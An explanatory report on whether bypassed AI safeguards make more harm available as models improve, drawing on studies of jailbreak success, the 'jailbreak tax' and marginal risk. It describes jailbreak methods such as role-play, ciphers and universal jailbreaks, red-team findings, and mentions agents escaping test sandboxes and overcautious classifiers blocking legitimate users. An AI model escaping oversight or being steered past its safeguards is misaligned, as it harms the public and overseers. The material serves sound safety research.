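# How the harm available through bypassed AI safeguards changes as models become more capable

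## What are AI safeguards, and what does it mean to bypass them?

AI safeguards are measures developers use to try to stop general-purpose AI models from giving harmful help, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, violence or self-harm. These models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which produce text and computer code in response to a request, or prompt. Some safeguards are built into the model through training that makes it decline certain requests. Others include filters on what goes in and comes out, rules for closing accounts, and limits on who may use the model. People have been finding ways to bypass safeguards since chatbots became popular in late 2022.

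Language models need safeguards because of how developers build them. A model acquires its skills from patterns in an enormous body of text. This text includes encyclopedia entries, news stories and computer programs from across the internet, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star. Developers don't choose each fact the model learns. They can remove some material from the data, but much of the knowledge that worries them is hard to separate from useful knowledge. The chemistry that explains a household accident also explains how to cause one, and a program that can find mistakes in code can also find the ones an attacker could exploit. According to the article, a model in its raw form will describe how to make dangerous substances if a user coaxes it.

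Most safeguards restrict access to a model's abilities without removing them. A user who bypasses the safeguard can use whatever the model can do, and that varies from one model to the next.

### The layers

The first safeguard is refusal training. The developer shows the model thousands of requests it should not answer and uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards wanted responses, to make it more likely to decline them. This training carries over only partly to forbidden requests that were not among the examples.

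Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read a model's traffic and block what they judge harmful. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says the classifiers around its Claude Fable 5 model sort cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk "dual use", low-risk "dual use", and benign work such as debugging. Dual-use requests are hard to classify because a security professional and a criminal may type the same words, differing only in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed. Anthropic therefore sets a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to avoid missing more harmful ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that cautious classifiers also stop ordinary users from doing things they are allowed to do.

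Account enforcement targets the user instead of the request. Companies monitor activity for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Anthropic caught a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers this way, after they had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. As that case suggests, enforcement often comes after the model has helped. Companies also have to find a few bad accounts among a very large number, and they are wary of banning legitimate customers.

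Access limits are the bluntest layer of safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to a few organisations because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it would do much the same with similar technology. A limit can also apply to only one kind of work. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to refuse penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weak points) until the company has better ways to restrict such help to people it can trust.

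Developers combine these measures because each of them can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the engineers' term "defence-in-depth" for this approach, in which a request that gets past one layer may still be stopped by the next. There is some evidence that combining layers helps. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) reports that nearly every bypass technique tested could be detected by at least one safety filter, so earlier studies, which tested models without filters, may have overstated how well those techniques work in practice. However, a technique that one filter catches can still work on a product that uses a different filter or none.

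### The vocabulary of bypassing

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and "bypass" means the same thing here. MLCommons (2026), an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, stresses that the simplest jailbreaks require only the public prompt box, not access to the model's inner workings or training data.

A harmless example illustrates the other terms. Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that can answer questions about every detective novel in stock, and the owner has trained it never to give away an ending. A customer who words a question so that the chatbot reveals one ending has found a jailbreak. If the same wording works for any novel in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of forbidden requests. In a role-play jailbreak, the customer gives the chatbot or themselves an invented part, story or purpose, for example by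 claiming to be the novelist checking the proofs. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, lists role-play among the techniques in use. It reports that developers have blocked early personas such as "DAN", but that role-play can still succeed, particularly in combination with other methods.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to defeat a model's safeguards so that the developer can find the weaknesses before others do. It can succeed quickly. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting.

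A helpful-only model is a version without refusal training, which shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Developers share such versions with outside testers. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute test models without guardrails during work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

Attack success rate, the most commonly reported number in this field, is the share of attempted bypasses that produce the forbidden help. If a hundred customers try and twelve learn who did it, the rate is 12%. The figure means little without knowing how many tries each attacker had. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that sophisticated attackers succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. If the attempts were independent, which in practice they are not, a success rate of only about 7% per attempt would produce that result. It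 also matters which layers were switched on and what the testers counted as a success. Many count any answer that stays on the forbidden topic, even an incorrect one, so a chatbot that names the wrong murderer would score the same as one that names the right one.

### Why refusal training fails

Most later discussion starts from two explanations of why jailbreaks work, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* a few months after GPT-4's release. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, tried about 30 kinds of prompt on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and labelled the answers by hand. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The training held up well against plain requests, with GPT-4 complying with 3% of them and Claude with none. But at least one jailbreak worked for each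 of the 32 requests on every model.

Wei and colleagues' first explanation is competing objectives. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually don't conflict, but a jailbreak can create a situation in which refusing would go against the model's training to be helpful. One family of prompts that relied on instruction-following got forbidden help from GPT-4 for 25% of the requests. When Wei and colleagues inverted the instructions and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, the figure fell to zero. They attribute the problem to what the training rewards rather than to the model's size, so they see no reason why a larger model trained in the same way should be free of it.

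The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Developers train a model's general abilities on a vast and varied body of text but its refusals on a much smaller set of examples, so the model will understand some requests that are phrased unlike any refusal example. If the bookshop's owner wrote all the practice questions in English, the chatbot may give away the ending to a customer who asks in Welsh.

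This is the explanation that bears on capability growth, since each new ability may let a model answer kinds of requests that its refusal training never covered. Wei and colleagues found a small but clear example. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand requests in a certain text encoding, and 91% of its answers to them were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and it gave forbidden help for 34% of the same requests. The weaker model was safer here because it did not understand the requests. A filter would also need to read the encoding to block them. Wei and colleagues expected such gaps to multiply as models learned more, and they argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

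Other results from the same experiments point the other way. The most successful role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% of those to GPT-4, and none of those to Claude v1.3, which Anthropic appears to have trained specifically against harmful role-play. That model also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, which is a drawback. So a newer model can resist old attacks while becoming vulnerable to new ones. The prediction about growth was also conditional, since Wei and colleagues wrote that scale may make the mismatch worse if developers do not extend safety training to match.

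Their account is still useful, though nobody has quite confirmed it. They could not see how OpenAI or Anthropic trained the models they tested, so they had to infer causes from behaviour, and those models are now long out of date. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and adds that the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also starts from both explanations.

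### Bypassed, missing or removed

News reports use "jailbreak" for several different events, and the differences affect what anyone can conclude about stronger models.

A safeguard is bypassed when it is in place and working but someone gets around it. The covert tests in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, are a recent example. In the spring of that year, GAO investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for information that would help someone plan an attack. All four services responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past these measures with common techniques and obtained usable material from each service in under 12 hours. The tests show that this was possible in spring 2026, but not much about how often it would work. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During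 Testing*, GAO acknowledged that there were too few trials for statistics or for comparing the four services, and its investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience.

In other cases the safeguard was missing, so there was nothing to bypass. GAO's earlier spotlight gives the example of a system that fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. A developer may also switch safeguards off on purpose. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents escaped the closed environments, or sandboxes, in which their developers were testing them. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* points out that this happened during tests of hacking ability with the guardrails off. Those incidents are evidence of what the models could do, but they provide almost no evidence of how hard the released versions are to jailbreak.

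It is not always clear whether a safeguard was bypassed or missing. In April 2026 the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network for users who falsely claimed to be testing its defences. LayerX reported this to Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later. According to The Star, closing it would also have hindered companies that really were testing their own networks. It seems fair to describe this either as a successful role-play jailbreak or as a missing safeguard that the developer had chosen not to build.

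Safeguards can also be removed from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Someone running such a model on their own machine can undo its refusal training, and an online service's classifiers and account bans don't apply there. The newsletter Control Plane describes open models as easy to "jailbreak" because people can download and modify them. This usage is common, but it conflates tricking a model with altering it. Removing safeguards now takes far less skill than it did. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that a job that was very complicated a year earlier could now be done from a phone.

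The three need different remedies. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) notes that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. The company can also add a missing safeguard, if it is willing to make the model less useful to legitimate users. But it cannot repair a copy of a model that a stranger has downloaded and altered, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes fundamental limits on how thoroughly open-weight models can be safeguarded.

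### The question

How much damage a jailbreak can do depends on what an attacker can then get the model to do, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. A prompt that gets a clumsy paragraph from one model might get a competent plan from its successor. But the successor may also be much harder to trick, depending on the developer's work as well as the model's ability. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each bypassed for less than $300. As models become more capable, does a bypass make more harm available, and can safeguards improve fast enough to compensate?

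## What decides how much harm a bypass makes available?

A bypass adds harm only if someone wants to do harm, gets past the safeguards, and then succeeds where they would otherwise have failed. A simple formula combines these conditions:

extra harm = number of people who try × chance of a bypass × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × damage per success

A success here is a completed harm, such as a break-in to a company's network, not just a forbidden answer. The difference in brackets is uplift, the ability a person gains from the model beyond what other available tools would give. The baseline is the person's chance of success without the bypassed model but with search engines, books, software and other AI models.

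Greater capability most directly raises the chance of success with the model, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and can help with more of the task. It may also raise the number of people who try, since a crime that once needed a specialist can start to look feasible to others. Damage per success may grow if attackers move on to larger targets. The chance of a bypass can rise or fall, as the experiments by Wei and colleagues showed. The baseline depends on the capability of other models, because when competitors catch up, someone who can't get past one company's safeguards has better alternatives.

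Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied a similar formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage. They first set these values for attackers with little or no AI, then estimated how AI would change them, a method described in the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). With the best models of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because attackers who try more often are more likely to be detected.

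These results assume unrestricted access to the AI, equivalent to a 100% chance of bypass. They therefore describe how much harm safeguards have to prevent, not how much gets through. They are also rough. Most of the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 role-playing five different security experts. Nine human experts, who covered only one scenario, expected much larger increases than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

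### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a crime that 1,000 people attempt each year, first with an early model, then with a more capable and better protected one, and finally after other models have caught up.

| | Early model | More capable model, stronger safeguards | Same model, after others catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
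| Chance of a bypass | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of success without the bypassed model | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Chance of success with it | 2% | 11% | 11% |
| Extra successes from the bypass | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Successes that would have happened anyway | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| All successes | 15 | 15 | 81.5 |

With the early model, 500 people, half of those who try, get past the safeguards. Each gains one percentage point in their chance of success, which makes 5 extra successes. The next model gives ten times the uplift, but only a tenth as many people get past its safeguards, so there are still 5 extra successes. If the chance of a bypass had only halved, to 25%, there would have been 25. For the extra harm to stay the same, the chance of a bypass has to fall by the same factor as uplift grows.

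In the last column, the developer has changed nothing, but other models have raised the baseline to 8%. The bypass therefore adds only three percentage points, or 1.5 successes. The developer could truthfully report that the harm added by bypasses of its model had fallen by 70%, even though the total number of successful crimes would have risen more than fivefold over the same period.

The example assumes that the same 1,000 people would try with or without the model. If someone tries only because the model exists, the model accounts for their whole chance of success. The example also assumes that every success does the same damage, but a rare success that kills thousands of people can do more harm than many small frauds.

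### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that debates about the misuse of open-weight models should focus on marginal risk. The same reasoning applies to models whose safeguards have been bypassed. If a jailbroken model reveals dangerous information that a web search would also have found, the model adds little risk.

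Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who is behind it, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against it, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They concluded only that the studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the risks were small.

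In their own two analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But they judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and the defences were weak.

The first judgement now looks dated. It rested on a lack of evidence that attackers had used open models in this way, and it assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Anthropic was restricting Claude Mythos because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities. Kapoor and colleagues may still have been right in early 2024, since an estimate of marginal risk can become outdated when capabilities change.

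Estimates of how much harm a bypass adds also depend heavily on which baseline the analyst picks. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. In the paper's worked example, the same model with the same safeguards adds 5 successes relative to the first baseline and 1.5 relative to the second.

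Measuring risk against a baseline that includes competitors' models can also weaken safeguards. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks allow them to reduce their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how each such step might add little risk by itself while total risk climbs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects most strongly to such comparisons for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw a released model if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

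The discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. If one of them stopped work, the chance would still be 96%, so each could claim to add only about three percentage points.

Marginal risk is still useful to a company deciding whether to strengthen a safeguard, because it measures the difference the safeguard would make. It can't show whether the world is becoming more dangerous, which requires measuring total risk against the old baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms rather than as a proportion, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

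### Long tasks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak's success rate on a single request is a suitable measure for a task that needs one answer, but many of the most serious harms would need a long series of answers. Suppose a task requires ten forbidden answers and a jailbreak works on 30% of requests. The chance of getting all ten in one pass is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. With a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%. The second jailbreak is only about three times as reliable on each request, but roughly 100,000 times as likely to get all ten answers.

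This is why Anthropic's researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that non-experts gain significant uplift only if the model answers nearly all their questions reliably, correctly and in detail. To illustrate the effect of safeguards, they use a 50-step process in which each step has a 95% chance of success with a full answer and 50% with half the detail. Their most successful red-teamer got full answers to six of ten test questions, so they assume full answers at 60% of steps and partial ones at the rest. On those assumptions, the safeguards cut the chance of completing the process about 100,000-fold. The researchers acknowledge that real steps are not independent and that people can recover from a bad answer by asking again.

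Retries greatly increase the chance of getting every answer. If each attempt still has a 30% chance of success, someone who can make five attempts at each of the ten answers has a 16% chance of collecting them all. With ten attempts at each, the chance is 75%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the person can recognise a good answer, which non-experts often can't.

Account bans have the opposite effect. Suppose the company closes an account after one failed request in ten, at random. The person with the 30% jailbreak can now retry as often as they like, but has only a 12% chance of collecting all ten answers before losing the account. The person with the universal jailbreak has a 95% chance because their requests rarely fail. Bans are therefore less effective against dangerous jailbreaks than against unreliable ones, unless the company can detect successful jailbreaks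 as well as failed ones.

Capability also affects how many answers a task needs. Suppose a stronger model can cover in three answers what took its predecessor ten. A jailbreak that works on 30% of requests would then get every answer in one pass 2.7% of the time, up from about 0.0006%, even though the safeguards would be stopping the same share of requests as before.

### Measuring a bypass in time

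A banned user can open another account, and a blocked one can look for a new jailbreak, so safeguards mostly delay a persistent person. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses this delay to connect red-teaming results to expected harm.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. A developer can argue that the model is unable to give dangerous help, or that the measures around it are enough to prevent misuse. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer can make only the second argument. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer in that position, whose model could help novices who have less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm.

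The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. It then pays a red team to get the model to answer them, and records how many requests each member gets answered over time. Bans would keep interrupting this work, so instead of banning members, the developer adds a time penalty whenever one would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

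The results go into a formula for annual risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts in a year and *D* is the damage per success. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after a person has spent time *t* on the attempt, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk once for a world with the safeguarded model and once for a world without it, and the difference is the uplift. (The paper's printed equation for the world without the model uses the curve for the unsafeguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

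The formula counts safeguards as a delay. If a model without safeguards would give someone a certain chance of success after 20 days, and getting past the safeguards takes another 30, they reach that chance after 50 days. Many people will have given up by then. The formula has no separate term for the chance of a bypass, because it assumes that anyone who spends long enough can get past any safeguard.

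The more capable a model is, the more work its safeguards have to add to cancel the advantage it gives. Suppose a novice would need 60 days to reach a given chance of success without AI, but only 20 with an unsafeguarded model. Safeguards cancel that advantage if they add 40 days of work. If the next model cuts the work to 5 days, its safeguards have to add 55. The requirement can't exceed 60 days, because beyond that point the novice would do better without the model. This limit doesn't apply to tasks a novice can't do without AI, where safeguards have to add more work than the novice is willing to do.

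Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. Risk builds up gradually because people need time to carry out their plans, and in their example it takes three months to cross the developer's threshold. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it has time to act.

Those three months come from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The calculation assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, even after a jailbreak becomes public. They also concede that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or when the harm could follow within days. A more capable model can reduce both the number of requests a task takes and the time before harm follows. That would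 weaken the safety case even if the safeguards were just as hard to bypass.

### Does harm grow in jumps, or stay limited?

Harm could grow suddenly because one hard step can keep an attack's chance of success low. Murray and colleagues calculate that chance by multiplying the chances of success at each step. In a hypothetical five-step attack, a novice completes four of the steps 90% of the time each and the other only 1% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds about 0.7% of the time. A model that makes the four easy steps certain raises this only to 1%, while a model that raises the hard step to 50% raises it to about 33%. Several generations of models could therefore have little effect on the chance of success before one increases it sharply.

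The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' work described such a bottleneck in attacks on large infrastructure. They judged that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to complete the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. Attackers already skilled at such exploits would gain less, which suggests that novices benefit most from such a jump, though the evidence is mixed. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase with the models of the time, but Murray and colleagues found no consistent link between an attacker's skill and the uplift across all nine scenarios.

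The same multiplication can keep harm low. If the 1% step is physical work that advice barely improves, perfect answers to every other question still leave the attack with a 1% chance of success. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about biological weapons, where information may not be the main barrier. They cite two early studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, so their evidence about information is now weaker than the argument about physical barriers. That argument applies less to cyberattacks, where most of the work happens on a computer.

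The harm is also limited because few people want to cause serious harm, so even a large uplift may add very little if only a handful try. But the number who try isn't fixed, and Murray and colleagues generally estimate more attacks as AI makes them easier. Even a handful of attempts is dangerous if one success could kill thousands of people.

Defenders can use the same models, for example to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers reach them. In the last column of the worked example, defences that halved everyone's chance of success would cut total successes from 81.5 to about 41, while perfect safeguards on the one model would remove only 1.5. To achieve this, defenders need access to good models and must act on what they find, both of which Kapoor and colleagues list as assumptions. A wide safety margin can hinder that work.

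## Do bypassed models give more dangerous answers as they become more capable?

Studies that use the same bypass on several models generally find that the bypassed answers get better as the models become more capable. In the most detailed study, bypassed answers improved faster than the answers ordinary users get. These comparisons leave aside how often the bypass works, which also differs between models. The evidence is good for short factual questions and much weaker for long tasks.

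### How jailbreaks spoil answers

Early researchers often counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success, and many papers reported success rates near 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) looked at what the models had written. One earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak based on translation. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test, most of the answers were empty or incoherent.

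They built an automated scorer, StrongREJECT, in which a language model grades each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

*Refused* is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it did not. The other two terms are ratings between 0 and 1, so an answer that says nothing useful scores as badly as a refusal. The researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. Compared with their ratings, StrongREJECT's scores were too high by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from a simple search for refusal phrases were too high by 0.48.

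Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making models worse at answering. To test ability separately from willingness, they tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered without them. They also used the jailbreaks when asking GPT-4o harmless exam questions. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers.

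Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Few people have the expertise to check whether a dangerous answer is correct, so Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. They measured the "jailbreak tax", the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, only on questions the model answered, so refusals did not count as errors. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, but the worst reduced it by up to 92%. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax, and the tax was no higher on harder mathematics problems.

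Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For most jailbreaks, the tax was about as high in the largest model as in the smaller ones. This is only partly reassuring, because jailbroken answers can improve even if the tax never changes. If a jailbreak always removes a third of a model's accuracy, a model that improves from 60% to 90% without the jailbreak will improve from 40% to 60% with it.

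### The tax on newer models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models become more capable. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. Nineteen disguised the text with some kind of cipher, and the other nine used methods such as role-play and injected instructions.

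The questions were all harmless and came from five multiple-choice tests of biology and related science. They served as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the model to work through the question and kept the best result, since a real attacker would look for whatever worked best. They did the same without a jailbreak to find the model's normal accuracy.

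The table shows averages across the five tests, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' results for each test. The relative loss is the average of the five separate losses, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the averages in the other columns.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Jailbroken accuracy | Absolute loss (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
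| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

Here, both the absolute and the relative loss in accuracy fell. Absolute loss is the number of percentage points the jailbreak removes, and relative loss is the share of normal accuracy it removes. For example, a model that drops from 20% to 10% loses only 10 points but half its accuracy.

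A shrinking tax means that someone who bypasses the safeguards gains more from a better model than an ordinary user does. If a developer replaces a model that answers 60% of questions correctly with one that answers 85%, the ordinary user gains 25 percentage points. If the jailbreak causes the relative losses in the first and last rows of the table, the person using it goes from about 40% to about 78%, a gain of 38 points. The measured average gains are similar, at 22 points for the ordinary user and 36 for the person with the jailbreak.

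The contrast is greatest on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that mostly requires recall. Between the weakest and strongest configurations, normal accuracy rose from 82% to 90%, while jailbroken accuracy rose from 55% to 88%. This extra gain can't continue for long, because once jailbreaking barely reduces accuracy, jailbroken answers can improve only as fast as the model does.

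### Why the loss shrinks

Much of the improvement came from models getting better at reading ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that a model's success at decoding the text strongly predicted whether it answered correctly. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. In 2023, Wei and colleagues saw a similar difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, although they studied refusals rather than accuracy.

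The tax for the other jailbreaks, including role-play, fell much earlier. It dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then mostly stayed below 10%. The averages in the table therefore describe someone who picks at random from a list that is two-thirds ciphers. A competent attacker would choose a jailbreak that works and doesn't make the answers worse. One automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% at maximum thinking effort.

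Some of the reduction also came from thinking effort, meaning how much the model reasons before it answers. Zhu and colleagues used the maximum effort setting only for Opus 4.6, and without it Opus 4.6 lost about as much as Opus 4.5. The results therefore don't show how much less Haiku 4.5 could have lost with more effort. When the models are compared without the extra effort, the loss still falls sharply, from 33.1% to 11.4%.

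The two studies covered different ranges of ability, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Nikolić and colleagues. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Nikolić and colleagues tested, normally answered 83% of its WMDP biology questions correctly, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study. The tax may start to fall only in models stronger than these two.

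The two studies also used different jailbreaks. Some of those that reduced performance most in the earlier study used another language model to rewrite the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates. A better model can learn to read a cipher, but it can't recover a detail that a rewrite has left out. Running both sets of jailbreaks on the same range of models would show which explanation matters more.

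### Where the loss remains

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on reasoning than on recall. Across all the models, the average relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.0% on WMDP biology. Zhu and colleagues suggest that processing a complicated jailbreak may use up capacity that the model needs for reasoning, but they did not test this. They call the pattern suggestive because they had only five tests, which also differ in other ways.

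Even the strongest configuration's accuracy fell from 97% to 73% on CloningScenarios, a test of multi-step laboratory planning. Questions on that test are long, and ciphers made them much longer. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced accuracy more, so length may explain part of the loss. But 73% was still far above the 40% that Haiku 4.5 scored with a jailbreak, and above the 58% it scored without one.

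Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on longer tasks, which are closer to what a serious attacker would need. They gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks and let it search the web and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on multiple-choice questions. The losses ranged from under 2% to 76%.

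That result could mean that the tax still gives real protection on long tasks, or that the jailbreaks were badly suited to them. Zhu and colleagues adapted methods designed for single questions, and they expect a more skilled attacker might lose less. They tested only one model this way, so the result can't show whether the loss on long tasks shrinks as models become more capable.

Anthropic's researchers tested only Anthropic models, the strongest of which was Opus 4.6, so the study does not cover Claude Mythos or Fable 5. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The accuracy figures therefore show how useful an answer would be if a jailbreak worked, not what attackers can get today.

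Multiple-choice scores also understate the damage, because a model that can't read a question may still guess the answer. If every question had four options, a rough correction for guessing would raise the relative loss to about 56% for Haiku 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. The loss would still fall steeply from the less capable model to the more capable one.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the jailbreak tax in their safety cases. That seems right for short questions. A developer that wanted to claim that the tax provides some protection would need to measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task, and measure it again for each new model.

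### Harmful text from 23 models

Accuracy on harmless questions measures danger only indirectly. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) examined more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models in 13 families, covering 15 categories such as fraud, self-harm, weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers used the same kind of work pretext on every model instead of a conventional jailbreak prompt, and each model produced harmful material in all 15 categories.

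Ma and colleagues conclude that outputs become more harmful and more varied as capability grows, but their statistics support the claim about variety better. The correlation between variety and capability was 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation that strong would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The correlation for harmfulness was 0.35, which would arise by chance about 15% of the time and is not statistically significant.

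They suggest that safety training may reduce how severe the outputs are without narrowing the range of harmful topics a capable model can cover. The weaker result could also come from how they measured severity and capability.

The measure of capability was each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. These ratings reflect general usefulness and style as well as expertise, so a model's rating could rise because people like how it writes, even if it is no better at chemistry or hacking.

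The severity score was the average of the StrongREJECT score and a second measure. For the second, GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, compared outputs from different models and chose the more harmful one. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.41), and neither involved checking whether harmful instructions would work. Stronger models tend to write more detailed and persuasive answers, which could raise their scores even when the content was wrong.

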